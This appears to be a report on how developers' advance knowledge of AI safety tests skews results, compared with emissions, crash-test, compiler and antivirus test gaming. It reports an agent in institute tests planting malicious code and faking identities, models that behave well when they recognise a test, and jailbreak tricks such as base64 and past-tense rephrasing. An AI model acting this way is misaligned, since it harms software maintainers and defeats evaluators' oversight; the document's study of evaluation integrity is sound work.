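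American testing is voluntary as well. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to pre-release reviews, The Next Web reports. An executive order of 2 June also led to a set of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, which the White House completed by August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). In September, CBS News reported that the government had not published its framework for testing AI models (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Without it, outsiders can't tell what participating developers learn about the tests in advance.

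These interruptions make it harder to compare even models from the same company. In late July, the British institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs. Seventeen involved Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1. In one, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the companies' cyber safeguards.

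Anthropic later reported severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. By then the company knew what had gone wrong in the British institute's tests. The decline may reflect a broad improvement or fixes aimed at similar situations, and the institute had no chance to check which before launch. Anthropic cautions that the simulation doesn't predict behaviour in the real world.

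### Developers testing one another

When developers write the tests, the developer that wrote a test has the most advance knowledge of it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) published the results of its tests in August, comparing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models, including o3 and o4-mini.

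One of OpenAI's tests measured whether a model keeps to its system prompt when a user tries to talk it into breaking the rules. People attacking particular OpenAI models had written the user messages, and OpenAI replayed them unchanged to Claude. Both Claude models did slightly better than o3, which OpenAI said was to be expected because the attacks targeted its own models.

The bias arises because the testers keep attacks that have worked on the owner's model. That model therefore starts with a failure rate near 100% on the items, while a rival fails only on the attacks that also work on it. Once the owner trains on those failures, its model can score better than the rival's. In the following invented example, two models each fail 10% of the time in use. The attacks that break the owner's model also break the rival's 30% of the time, and the owner's fix removes 95% of its model's failures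 on the items but almost none elsewhere.

| Stage | Owner's model, on the items | Rival's model, on the items | Either model, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| After the fix | 5% | 30% | About 10% |

The rival looks much safer before the fix and much less safe after it, though the two models are equally safe in use throughout. OpenAI's actual results probably mix both stages. The testers found their attacks on specific versions of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI runs this test on its new releases, so some of the models in the comparison may already have benefited from earlier results. The published scores don't show which effect was larger for o3.

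#### Whose refusals the grader recognises

A developer's familiarity with its own models can also affect the grading. OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks with 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, and an automatic grader scored the answers. Claude scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large sample of the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors caused most of this gap. The grader often misjudged answers that steered the user towards something harmless instead of refusing, and these errors were more common for Claude.

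In one case, a landlord wanted to exclude families and disabled people without breaking anti-discrimination laws. Claude Opus 4 recommended lawful criteria, such as credit scores, that apply equally to every applicant. The grader marked this response as a failure. A developer that regularly uses such a grader can correct the grader's errors in scoring its own models, or train its models to refuse in ways the grader recognises, but a rival seeing the test for the first time cannot do either.

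The models' real weaknesses also differed. Claude was most vulnerable to harmful requests rephrased as questions about the past, which o3 resisted better. Most of o3's failures came from requests encoded in base64, a few translations into less common languages, and some combinations of tricks. A test would therefore favour o3 if it included more questions about the past, or Claude if it included more encoded requests. OpenAI said it wasn't aiming for exact comparisons and cautioned against drawing sweeping conclusions from the results.

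#### Anthropic's own audit tool

The tests Anthropic wrote for its half of the exercise also did not favour its own models. OpenAI's o3 appeared better aligned than Anthropic's Claude models, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. A few months later, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, its automated audits placed the new model slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.

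As in the invented example, the owner was behind at first and ahead after more training. Sonnet 4.5's test-like safety training and its frequent suspicion of being tested may have raised its score. The lead is so small that a modest advantage from either could have decided the order.

Another possible explanation is that Sonnet 4.5 had simply improved. The comparison involved newer models from both companies. OpenAI had also seen Anthropic's results from the summer exercise and reported that GPT-5 was better in several of the areas they covered, including sycophancy and cooperation with misuse. Telling these explanations apart would require a test that neither company had written or trained against.

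Anthropic has since made its audit tool, Petri, freely available, according to the company's *Alignment Science Blog*. Any developer can now run Petri on its own models before an evaluator does. This should make advance knowledge more equal, but it also lets every developer make fixes that work mainly on Petri's scenarios.

### Measuring the effect of advance knowledge

No published study appears to have measured how much different developers repair before outside tests, or how much those repairs change how the developers rank. The evidence is indirect. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts show that some developers repair what government testers find, and the institutes' results show that safeguards vary greatly between developers, but nobody has estimated how much of that variation comes from repairs made with the tester.

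An evaluator could estimate the effect of advance knowledge by giving each model two tests of similar difficulty, one from an organization that had worked with the developer and one from an organization that had not. If a developer's lead shrinks on the unfamiliar test, the size of the drop is a rough measure of how much advance knowledge helped. Developer A's lead over D, for example, would vanish if A knew no more about the unfamiliar test than D did. The evaluator would need to run both tests on the same version of each model, before the developers had time to fix any problems either test found.

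## Evidence from vehicle emissions and crash testing

Nobody has measured how much AI developers' pre-test fixes reduce failures in use, but vehicle regulators can make the equivalent measurement by putting a car through an official test and then measuring the same car, or similar cars, on the road. Four practices can improve the official result, but their effects outside the test differ greatly.

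An owner may repair a faulty car before its inspection. A manufacturer may tune a model to test conditions it knows in advance. Someone may prepare a special car for the test or substitute a different one. A manufacturer may also install software that detects the test and changes how the car runs.

| Practice | Closest equivalent in AI | Effect outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Repair before inspection | A pre-test fix that works for ordinary users | Real, while the repair lasts |
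| Tuning to a known test | A pre-test fix aimed at one benchmark | Often small |
| A specially prepared or substituted car | Submitting a version the public doesn't receive | None |
| Software that detects the test | A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test | None |

### Repairs before an inspection

California requires most petrol cars more than eight years old to pass an emissions inspection, called Smog Check, every two years. Many garages offer cheap or free pre-inspections, so owners can find and repair faults before the official test. According to the California Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Performance Report* (2026), about 7% of the 19 million cars from model year 2000 or later tested in 2024 and 2025 failed their first official test. Roadside tests suggest that the true rate is closer to 15%.

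For the roadside tests, police officers direct randomly chosen cars to an inspection area, where state staff run a shortened version of Smog Check. The result has no legal consequences for the driver. Nearly 40% of drivers refused, and their cars were almost three years older on average than the tested cars, so the roadside figure may be too low.

To estimate how much of the gap came from early repairs, the California Bureau of Automotive Repair looked at the three months before owners' deadlines, when about half of all inspections take place. The daily failure rate fell from 10% to 5% during those months. The bureau concluded that about 580,000 cars would have failed without early repairs. Counting those cars as failures raises the official failure rate from 7% to about 10%, which explains more than a third of the gap. The bureau attributes another two points to differences between the two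 groups of cars and says fraud accounts for at most about five, although these figures add up to slightly more than the gap.

This method assumes that the failure rate would have stayed level without a deadline. Owners of well-kept cars may choose different inspection dates from owners of neglected ones, which could produce a similar pattern. But Oregon's Department of Environmental Quality found that 25% of vehicles get repairs in the three months before their test, which also suggests that early repairs are common.

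In *Estimated Emission Reductions from California's Enhanced Smog Check Program*, Singer and Wenzel estimated how much pollution is prevented by repairs made before a car's official inspection. They compared roadside readings from 4,468 cars, taken up to a year before inspection, with official first-test results for cars of the same age. In most model years, emissions were higher at the roadside. Singer and Wenzel attributed 30% to 40% of the programme's total pollution reduction to maintenance before the inspection. That estimate rests partly on their assumption that real repairs caused three quarters of the difference between roadside and first-test emissions. Fraud and temporary preparation may have caused some of the rest.

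Early repairs, though useful, therefore make a fleet's official failure rate a poor guide to how many cars had faults. They also make the inspection programme look less useful than it is. *Evaluating Inspection and Maintenance Programs*, a 2001 National Academies review, points out that official test records miss any repair an owner makes in anticipation of the test. Similarly, if AI developers repair their models because they expect an outside test, the evaluator will find few failures, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the testing achieved little.

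### How long the repairs lasted

Some owners fix a car only well enough to pass inspection. The studies the National Academies reviewed differ on how common this is. In Arizona, half of the reduction in pollution on the road disappeared within a year, and 40% of the cars that failed one inspection also failed the next. In a Californian study, the average repaired car was back to its pre-repair emissions after two years. In another, about 80% of repaired cars seemed to have received lasting repairs, and their nitrogen oxide emissions stayed lower for at least a year.

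Singer and Wenzel followed cars that failed an emissions inspection, later passed, and then happened to be inspected again, often because the owner sold the car. Of those retested within two months, 20% failed. The rate rose only to 25% after 13 months, so most of the failures came from problems that were present almost immediately, not from gradual wear.

A faulty car's emissions can vary a great deal from day to day, so it may fail on Monday and pass on Thursday without any repair. Because inspectors retest only the cars that failed, these lucky passes are one reason the average repair looks more effective than it was. Emissions of unburnt fuel appeared to fall by 57% between the failing test and the passing one, but by only 41% when Singer and Wenzel used the next inspection instead. For carbon monoxide, the reduction shrank from 79% to 59%.

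An AI evaluator who retests only the items a model failed can make the same mistake, because many models answer the same prompt differently on different attempts. Suppose a model fails each of 1,000 items on 20% of attempts. On the first run it fails about 200. If the evaluator reruns those 200 without any change to the model, about 160 will pass, as if a fix had removed 80% of the failures. Rerunning all 1,000 items would show that the failure rate was still about 20%.

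Repairs can also work better under the inspection's conditions than elsewhere. California's inspection at the time tested a car at two steady combinations of speed and engine load. Singer and Wenzel found preliminary evidence that emissions fell much less in some real driving than in the inspection, using roadside sensors that read the exhaust of passing cars with a beam of light. *Reducing emissions from in-use vehicles* (Wenzel, 2001) evaluated Phoenix's inspection programme and found that carbon monoxide fell by about 13% in official tests but by 7% in roadside sensor readings.

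Recent Californian data also raise doubts about repairs made after a failed test. In 2024 and 2025, 65% of cars that had failed Smog Check and then passed failed a roadside test within a year, compared with 14% of cars that had passed the first time. The 65% figure comes from only 125 cars. Two years earlier it was 30% of 345 cars, and the California Bureau of Automotive Repair attributes the change to small samples. Cars that fail once are also likely to be in worse condition. But the Los Angeles Times' *‘Widespread fraud’ in California’s smog test program* reported a similar result from an earlier audit, in which 59% of one group of cars failed a roadside test within a year of their second station test.

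A fix to an AI model reaches every user at once and doesn't wear out the way a car part does, but later training can undo it. An evaluator who wants to know whether a fix lasted has to test later versions of the model as well as the one the developer repaired.

### Tuning cars to a known test

European regulators get a new car's official carbon dioxide figure from a standard laboratory test. Manufacturers know the procedure in advance and can tune their cars to it. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compares the official figures with those from ordinary driving. Its data come from fuel records kept by drivers in several European countries, often posted on consumer websites, and, more recently, from meters inside the cars.

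| Year | Official test | Excess of road emissions over the official figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | 9% |
| 2016 | Old | 42% |
| 2018 | New | 8% |
| 2022 | New | 14% |

The ICCT's figures for the old test come from Wheels Within Wales' *Mileage gap widens between test and true figures*, and those for the new test come from Clean Energy Wire (2024). By 2016, the average driver was spending about €400 a year more on fuel than the official figures implied. Official emissions from new cars had fallen by nearly 11% since 2012, but emissions on the road had fallen by only 2%.

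Some gap would exist even if manufacturers didn't tune cars for the test, because people drive fast, carry luggage and use air conditioning. Those habits are unlikely to have changed enough in 15 years to more than quadruple the gap. Manufacturers' growing skill at the test more plausibly explains most of the growth.

#### Whether buyers chose the wrong car

If every car emitted 42% more than its official figure, buyers would underestimate their fuel bills but could still tell which car was cleaner. The official figures put cars in the wrong order only if the gap differs between them, and it differs greatly between types of engine. ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* found that plug-in hybrids, which run on both petrol and a rechargeable battery, emitted about five times their official CO2 value on the road in 2023.

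Suppose a conventional car is officially rated at 120 grams per kilometre and a plug-in hybrid at 30. If the conventional car emits 14% more than its rating on the road, it emits 137 grams. If the hybrid emits five times its rating, it emits 150 grams, which makes it the dirtier car despite its much lower rating. With these average gaps, the ratings put the two cars in the wrong order whenever the conventional car's rating is higher than the hybrid's but less than 4.4 times as high. A hybrid charged every night will emit much less than the average hybrid.

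The main cause is that the official procedure assumes plug-in hybrids will drive on electricity far more than they do. A manufacturer can benefit from that assumption without tuning its cars, by selling more of these hybrids than its rivals. AI safety scores could go wrong in a similar way if one developer's model did better on a test's mix of requests than on the requests its users make.

Comparing manufacturers fairly therefore requires looking at each engine type separately. The European Environment Agency publishes the gap for each manufacturer and fuel type for cars first registered in 2021 and 2022. ICCT (2019) recommended that the labels buyers see reflect average fuel consumption on the road. Raising every label by the same percentage would not be enough, because it would leave the cars in the same order.

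#### Who gains from tuning

Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who benefits when firms game corrective policies?*, documented a sharp rise in the gaming of European carbon dioxide ratings. Gaming is their term for improving a car's measured figure without improving the car to match. It misleads buyers about fuel costs, but it also saves manufacturers the expense of building cleaner cars, and competition pushes them to pass on some of that saving through lower prices. In most of the paper's simulations, buyers were better off overall.

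In a brief on an earlier version of the work, Reynaert and Sallee estimated that, under many plausible assumptions, buyers' mistaken choices harmed them by roughly a tenth of what they gained from lower prices. Buyers were misled but lost little as a result. The extra carbon dioxide, however, harms everybody, including people who never bought a car. If narrow fixes made an AI model cheaper, its users might gain in the same way, but the victims of a fraud or a weapon that the model helped to create would get no such benefit.

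According to the brief, an emissions policy roughly triples the gain to a single manufacturer from gaming when all its rivals are honest. Buyers already prefer cars with better ratings, and the policy adds a second reason to want a better rating. If governments or large customers start to attach consequences to AI safety scores, developers may likewise have more reason to make fixes that raise the scores, including fixes that do little else.

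### The side of the car that nobody tested

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that crash-tests cars and publishes ratings, has measured how cars perform when a crash differs slightly from a known test. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, in which a quarter of the car's width strikes a barrier, to imitate the front corner of a car hitting a tree or a pole. IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side because many cars on the road carry no passenger.

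Manufacturers responded quickly. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 of them changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of these then earned the top rating, "good". IIHS then ran 40-mile-per-hour crash tests on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side.

Only one of the seven vehicles, the Hyundai Tucson, did well enough for a good rating on the passenger side too. The Buick Encore, Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 would have been rated acceptable, the Nissan Rogue and Subaru Forester marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. In the RAV4, the structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door opened. A buyer relying on the published ratings would have thought all seven equally safe.

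IIHS did not crash these models on the passenger's side before their manufacturers strengthened them, so its results don't give a value for g, the share of untargeted failures that a fix removes. Some of the differences between the two sides may also come from the brackets that hold the steering wheel and pedals, which can strengthen the driver's side of any car. IIHS thought that the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation between crashes, but the differences in the RAV4 and the Rogue are much too large for that.

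IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that meant protecting drivers sooner, according to its research chief, David Zuby, so they were not cheating. The rating misleads only readers who assume it covers both sides of the car. AI developers can likewise defend many pre-test fixes on the grounds that they protect users sooner.

#### Looking at the fix was not enough

With the bumper covers removed, IIHS's engineers could see that the RAV4 and the Rogue had different structures on the left and right. Those two had the most intrusion on the passenger's side. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical but performed much worse on the passenger's side than on the driver's. Their manufacturers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side, which an inspector can't see. In the Encore, the structure held up equally well on both sides, but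 the dummy's head slid between two airbags.

Likewise, a developer's description of a fix to an AI model can't show that the fix is broad, though it may reveal that the fix is narrow.

IIHS also ran an older test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4. Both did well. Countries where the driver sits on the right also use this test, so manufacturers who sell the same model worldwide have to protect both sides. No other organisation ran the small overlap test. This probably explains why the RAV4 did well in the older passenger-side test but so badly in the small overlap one. If several AI evaluators tested the same weakness under different conditions, developers might have a similar reason to make broader fixes.

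IIHS began to rate the passenger's side in 2017. In a later round, five of seven small SUVs earned good passenger-side ratings, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. Only one of seven had done so in the earlier group. The increase suggests that manufacturers could protect passengers well once a rating depended on it, but the groups are too small for a precise estimate of the improvement, and the later round may have included newer designs that differed in other ways.

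### Specially prepared and substituted cars

A tester learns little about ordinary cars from a specially prepared one. In California, the most blatant way to cheat on an emissions test is to test a different car. In "clean piping", a dishonest station samples the exhaust of a car it knows will pass and records the result for the customer's car. In "clean plugging", the modern equivalent, the station takes the computer data from a passing car or from a device that simulates one.

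The faulty car doesn't change, so it pollutes as much as before. When Meta submitted an experimental Llama 4 model to Chatbot Arena, the effect on readers was similar, because they took its score to describe the model they could download. The resemblance is only partial, because the experimental model was related to the released one.

California looks for this fraud by sending undercover cars with deliberately installed defects to inspection stations. A station that passes such a car has either missed the defect or ignored it. The state also searches its inspection records for suspicious patterns. Cases built on those records alone led to 1,356 licence revocations between 2016 and 2025. One could similarly check AI evaluators by giving them a model with known faults and counting how many they report.

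### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Researchers at West Virginia University found the first public signs of Volkswagen's cheating in a study of only three diesel cars. The ICCT had hired them to measure emissions in ordinary American driving. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), they fitted portable instruments to the cars and drove them on five Californian routes that included motorways, city streets and mountain roads.

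All three cars were certified as meeting the same limit on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and contribute to smog. On the road, car A exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and car B by a factor of 5 to 20. Car C stayed at or below the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold in the mountains. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies cars A and B as Volkswagens.

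A regulator's laboratory in California then put cars A and B through the standard certification test. Both passed easily, with car A emitting about half the permitted amount. On the road, car A had emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much per kilometre as in the laboratory.

Thompson and colleagues could rule out some innocent explanations. They checked all three cars for fault codes and found none. Diesel cars usually emit more just after a cold start, but the road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions. Cars B and C used the same type of exhaust treatment, so the technology alone didn't account for the difference between them. Car B averaged six times the limit over a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres, but it met the limit on flat stretches at a steady motorway speed.

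Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars. Their results did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated, but they gave regulators a reason to ask questions. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the board and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) investigated and demanded an explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained a "defeat device", software that detected the official test and switched the full emissions controls on only while the test ran.

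The EPA's first notice to Volkswagen covered about 482,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Later settlements covered about 590,000 vehicles, including larger models that emitted up to nine times the limit, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three crimes and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

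A pre-test fix, even a very narrow one, differs from a defeat device because it still works after the test. Evaluation awareness in AI models is more like a defeat device, but a model can learn it in training without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen installed its software on purpose. A regulator who finds a large gap between an AI model's test results and its behaviour in use should therefore do as the American agencies did with Volkswagen and investigate before accusing the developer of fraud.

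Regulators also had to approve the repairs that followed. Between January 2017 and July 2018, the EPA and California approved Volkswagen's modifications one group of cars at a time. In September 2017, they rejected the proposed modification for some manual-transmission Passats.

### What the reforms changed

A week after its first notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that its compliance checks would screen for defeat devices. European rules now require an on-road test for nitrogen oxides before a new type of car can go on sale, and national authorities also check cars already on the market. A manufacturer has no chance to prepare a car that someone else chooses for testing. In California, police choose cars for roadside tests at random, and the state's air board recruits randomly selected cars for detailed laboratory tests.

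Europe replaced its old laboratory test for carbon dioxide emissions with a more realistic one from September 2017. The gap between official and road emissions then dropped from 42% in 2016 to 8% in 2018, mostly because the official figures became more accurate rather than because cars became much cleaner. For example, a car that emitted 142 grams per kilometre on the road would have had an official figure of 100 with the old gap and about 131 with the new one.

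ICCT (2017) had warned that the new test procedure would not by itself close the gap between official and on-road emissions, and the gap soon began to grow again. Clean Energy Wire reports that official emissions fell by 7.3% between 2018 and 2022, while on-road emissions fell by only 2.3%. The gap widened by about 1.5 percentage points a year, compared with an average of 2.2 under the old procedure. Manufacturers may have been learning how to do better on the new test, although changes in which cars people bought or how they drove could also have contributed.

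New cars in Europe have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, so regulators can now track the gap between official and real-world values more directly. The European Environment Agency explains that the European Commission must use the data to check whether official values remain representative. The ICCT wants the EU to go further and correct manufacturers' official progress for the growing gap. Without that correction, manufacturers have the same incentive as before, even though the meters reveal the problem.

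California's results look better. Adjusted for the age of the cars, the roadside failure rate fell from 19% in 2018 to 14% in 2025, while the official rate stayed about the same. The gap narrowed during a campaign against dishonest stations, and the California Bureau of Automotive Repair believes the campaign helped.

### Where AI models differ from cars

Measuring failures in use is much harder for AI than for cars. A fuel meter counts litres the same way on a motorway and in a laboratory. To count harmful answers, somebody has to read private conversations, or have another model read them, and decide which answers were unacceptable. The developer also holds the records. European carmakers report their own meter readings too, but an outsider with a car and a portable instrument can check them. An outsider with an ordinary account can test a released AI model but can't see what other users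 ask it.

Random checks also suit some AI failures better than others. Pollution builds up over millions of journeys, so the average car matters most. Harm from an AI model that flatters its users or gives slightly wrong medical advice builds up in the same way over many conversations. But a model might help with a biological weapon in only one conversation in a million. A random sample of 35,000 conversations, about as many as the cars in California's latest roadside data, would then have only a 3% chance of including such a conversation. For failures this rare, deliberate tests like IIHS's staged crashes are a better guide than random checks.

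The RAV4's weak passenger side did not make crashes on that side more likely, so the risk to passengers depended on how often such crashes happened anyway. People who attack AI models, however, choose where to attack. If a developer strengthens its model against one kind of jailbreak, attackers will try others until one works. A narrow fix could then protect users even less than the calculation for developer A suggests, because that calculation assumes that the mix of real situations stays the same after the fix.

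## Evidence from software certification and product testing

Attackers look for whatever a software maker's last fix missed, as they do with AI models. Makers of security products, compilers and voting machines also often know much about a test before it begins and change their products to pass it. Testers' responses have ranged from ignoring these changes to banning some of them.

### Certificates that record only the final pass

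The Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. The vendor chooses and pays a licensed laboratory, and writes the list of security claims that the laboratory will check. The vendor learns of every fault the laboratory finds and can repair it and continue the evaluation. A certified product therefore has almost no known failures left on the test, regardless of how often it fails in use. The certificate does not show how many repairs the vendor made.

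Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria examined the economics of this arrangement in 2009. Laboratories compete for vendors, so a vendor can choose the laboratory it expects to be most lenient, and a strict one risks losing business. The people a bad product would harm, such as a bank's customers, have no say in the choice. Under an earlier American scheme, government staff evaluated products. That removed the incentive to be lenient, but the evaluations took so long that certified products were often out of date.

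Certified products can have simple faults. In 2008, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Anderson showed that they could tap the card data inside a certified PIN terminal, widely used in British shops, with a bent paperclip. The maker had protected the terminal's most sensitive parts against tampering but left a path to the wire that carried the data.

In a 2012 article on how certification fails, Murdoch, Mike Bond and Anderson traced the banking industry's standards to a 1970 report for the US Defense Department. A defence ministry that approves a computer for its own secrets suffers if the evaluation is poor, but a bank that approves a card terminal has less reason to insist on a strict evaluation because it may be able to pass the losses on to shops or customers.

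#### California's voting machines

In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned university-led teams to review voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, all of which already had federal and state approval. The vendors had known the official standards and had paid the laboratories that tested their systems. Diebold had further warning because researchers had been publishing flaws in its machines since 2003.

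The teams received the machines and their source code, and within weeks they found serious weaknesses in all three systems. The team reviewing Diebold's system confirmed that many of the worst flaws from earlier studies were still present in the version they examined. They also thought that fixing the defects one at a time was unlikely to make the system secure, because many of them came from its basic design.

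Vendors objected that a real attacker would not have the source code or unlimited time alone with a machine. That is a fair point about how likely an attack is, but it doesn't explain why the certification laboratories had approved the systems when they also had privileged access.

Bowen withdrew the approvals in August 2007 and restored them with conditions. She limited most polling places to one Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen machine each, mainly for voters with disabilities. The review shows that products with the same certificate could all have serious faults that an unfamiliar test would find quickly. It does not establish how much of the problem came from narrow repairs and how much from lax testing.

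### A compiler tuned to one benchmark

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, or SPEC, publishes sets of programs that computer makers run to show how fast their systems are. The results depend partly on the compiler, the software that turns a program's source code into instructions for the processor. SPEC gives vendors the source code, so they know the whole test in advance.

In February 2024, SPEC ruled against results that used an Intel compiler, mostly the 2022 version. The compiler sped up one of the suite's ten programs, which converts XML documents into other formats. According to SPEC's note, reproduced in ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024), the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset", and the technique was of little use elsewhere.

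TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* reports that an internal SPEC audit led to the finding and that about 2,600 results were affected. SPEC left them in its database with the note attached and refused to publish any more results that used the optimisation.

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared one of these results with one from a slightly faster processor of nearly the same design, tested with a newer compiler that lacked the optimisation. The second system was faster on nine of the ten programs but much slower on the XML program. The site estimated that the optimisation had raised overall scores by a single-digit percentage.

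A small gain in the overall score can come from a large gain on a single program. SPEC's overall score is a geometric mean, so making one program out of ten x times as fast multiplies the score by x^(1/10). To raise the score by 5% this way, the compiler would have to make that program about 63% faster. A customer who ran other software would get little or none of the gain. The 5% would also put an Intel system ahead of any rival whose real lead was smaller than 5%. The rivals had no matching advantage, since ServeTheHome saw no AMD results among those flagged.

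Intel's engineers may not have meant to mislead anyone. A reader commenting on ServeTheHome's first article suggested that compilers gradually come to score well on test programs because their makers run those same programs before every release.

#### How SPEC identifies a narrow optimisation

SPEC's rules at the time of the ruling (SPEC, 2020) already required that any optimisation speed up a wider class of programs than the benchmarks. SPEC also acknowledged in the rules that it is sometimes hard to draw an exact line between legitimate optimisations and ones that target only the benchmarks.

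SPEC's rules for its 2026 suites ban "benchmark specials", meaning methods tuned so narrowly to a benchmark that they wouldn't reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code. A method is a special if it recognises the benchmark by a name or file path, if the compiler contains parts of the benchmark's code or data, or if the method relies on information that could only have come from the benchmark.

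A vendor can clear its method by showing that it speeds up at least one independent piece of real-world code by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the method on and off. SPEC must be able to review the code, and nobody may alter it to resemble a benchmark. If a method meets both the test for a special and the test for clearing it, or meets neither, SPEC weighs less definite evidence, such as whether the method's preconditions are too specific to occur in ordinary programs or whether a community-run compiler has adopted it.

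The 1.75% requirement ensures that a method has some benefit outside the benchmark, but that benefit can be far smaller than the one on the benchmark. A method that made the XML program 63% faster and one other program 2% faster could pass if it didn't meet the definition of a special. The published score would greatly exaggerate what most customers gain.

SPEC also lets vendors tune openly. For a "peak" score, they may choose different compiler settings for each program. For the "base" score, which they must publish, they use the same settings for every program in a suite. The base score is meant to reflect what a customer gets without tuning each program, and the difference between the two scores roughly measures how much that tuning helped.

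SPEC has no independent auditors, so it relies partly on its members to check one another. If a company publicly claims a result, any SPEC member may request the full record of the test, which SPEC must make available to interested members within ten working days. A competitor can then look for unusual settings. It can also buy the same system and repeat the test, because SPEC requires the tested components to be available to customers.

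### Antivirus products prepared for the laboratory

In 2015, three antivirus laboratories, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, took action against two Chinese companies within about a week. Qihoo 360 had given the laboratories a product that most of its users didn't have. Tencent had submitted the same product its users had, but that product included a feature that was useful mainly in tests.

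#### Qihoo's different settings

Qihoo's product contained several detection engines, the components that recognise malicious files. Qihoo knew that testing laboratories use default settings because most users never change them. In every version it submitted, an engine from another company, Bitdefender, was on by default and Qihoo's own engine was off. iTnews' *Chinese security vendor caught cheating in AV test* reports that the laboratories found Qihoo's engine on and Bitdefender's off in the versions most users received. The laboratories said their data showed that the users' version would provide considerably less protection and raise more false alarms.

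The laboratories described their investigation of Qihoo in *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*. Qihoo confirmed that it had adjusted some settings for the tests and directed the product's online lookups to servers nearer the laboratories. After repeated questions, it also confirmed that the engine settings differed from the default settings users got. The laboratories revoked all the certifications and rankings they had awarded Qihoo that year.

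Qihoo denied sending the testers a different version of its software and withdrew from their tests, the South China Morning Post reported in *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. Users could switch on the Bitdefender engine themselves, but the score was for a configuration that few of them would have been using.

Later results from AV-TEST suggest how much the engines could matter. In October 2017 it tested the same version of Qihoo's product in two configurations and listed the results separately. The product scored 1 for protection with its default engine and 4 with engines from Avira and Bitdefender, with no change in its speed and usability scores. The software had changed since 2015, so these scores do not measure the earlier distortion. By listing configurations separately, however, a laboratory can give a vendor credit for the better one without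 implying that everyone has it.

#### Tencent's list of programs to skip

Tencent's antivirus product improved sharply from one month to the next in AV-TEST's performance test, which measures how much an antivirus program slows a computer down. AV-TEST's chief executive, Andreas Marx, said the improvement raised suspicion, according to the iTnews article *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*. The laboratory found that Tencent's scanner recognised the test programs by name and skipped them. The list of skipped programs grew each month to include the tools for the next test. When AV-TEST renamed the tools, the product's performance fell significantly.

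The optimisation was in all of Tencent's recent public versions, so comparing the tested product with the released one would not have exposed it. But it gave users minimal benefit and could weaken their protection, according to the laboratories' statement, reproduced by Cluley (2015) in *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests*. For instance, a scanner that trusts a file because of its name might miss malware with the same name. The laboratories revoked the affected awards and promised stricter controls.

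The laboratories may share some of the blame. A commenter on Cluley's site, who had worked on antivirus software 25 years earlier, argued that testers should always have randomised file names and obtained products from the same places as customers. Random names would have defeated Tencent's list, but downloading the product as customers do might not have exposed Qihoo, because some of its specially configured versions were on apparently public parts of its websites.

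The investigators also found settings labelled with the names of testing laboratories in products from Tencent, Baidu and Qihoo. They found no evidence that the settings gave Tencent's or Baidu's products a significant advantage, and in some cases the settings seemed to put those products at a disadvantage. Both companies gave explanations that the laboratories accepted. Code that recognises a tester is therefore a reason to investigate, but its effect on the score still has to be measured.

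#### What vendors must disclose

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include vendors and testers, now covers both practices in its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), though the standard doesn't name either company. It uses the term "golden sample" for a product made to do especially well in a test and not distributed to ordinary users. Vendors that formally take part in a test must tell the tester about any non-routine change that makes the tested product materially different from the one users receive. They must also disclose any feature they know prevents accurate testing, including special treatment of file names that testers are known to use.

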